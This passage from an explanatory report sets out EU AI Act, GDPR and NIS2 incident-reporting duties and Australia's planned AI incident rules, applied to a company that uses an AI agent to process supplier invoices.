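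| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the system accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, including against poisoned data and manipulated inputs | Postponed to the new dates |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models adversarially, reduce systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
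| 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | The same |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 depend on that classification, so they should have little practical effect before the new dates.

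Article 73 normally requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines. Neither guarantees that every company using a model will hear about an incident, so the invoice company still needs a notification clause in its contract.

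### What applies to the invoice agent

An agent that reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payments would not ordinarily be high-risk under the AI Act. Articles 15, 72 and 73 would therefore not apply to it, even after the postponed dates, and Article 55 applies to the model's developer. The agent would become high-risk if the company also used it to rank job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness.

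Other laws may already require a report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can supply missing details later. A sole trader's bank details are personal data, so a leak of the agent's supplier list could trigger this duty. Businesses in sectors covered by the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive may also have to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A forged invoice that the company catches before payment would usually trigger neither duty.

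Australia may add duties for AI companies, but it had not done so by November 2026. The government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident without publishing the findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and a third covers options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

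Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke more firmly about mandatory reporting, saying the government would introduce it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he plans to legislate for it in 2027, along with a new regulator. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that it is unclear how long the planned reporting period will be.

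Until such a law takes effect, the invoice company can't assume a foreign developer will tell it promptly about an incident. Its contract can require a first notice within, for example, 24 hours of a suspected compromise, sent to a security address that somebody checks at weekends.
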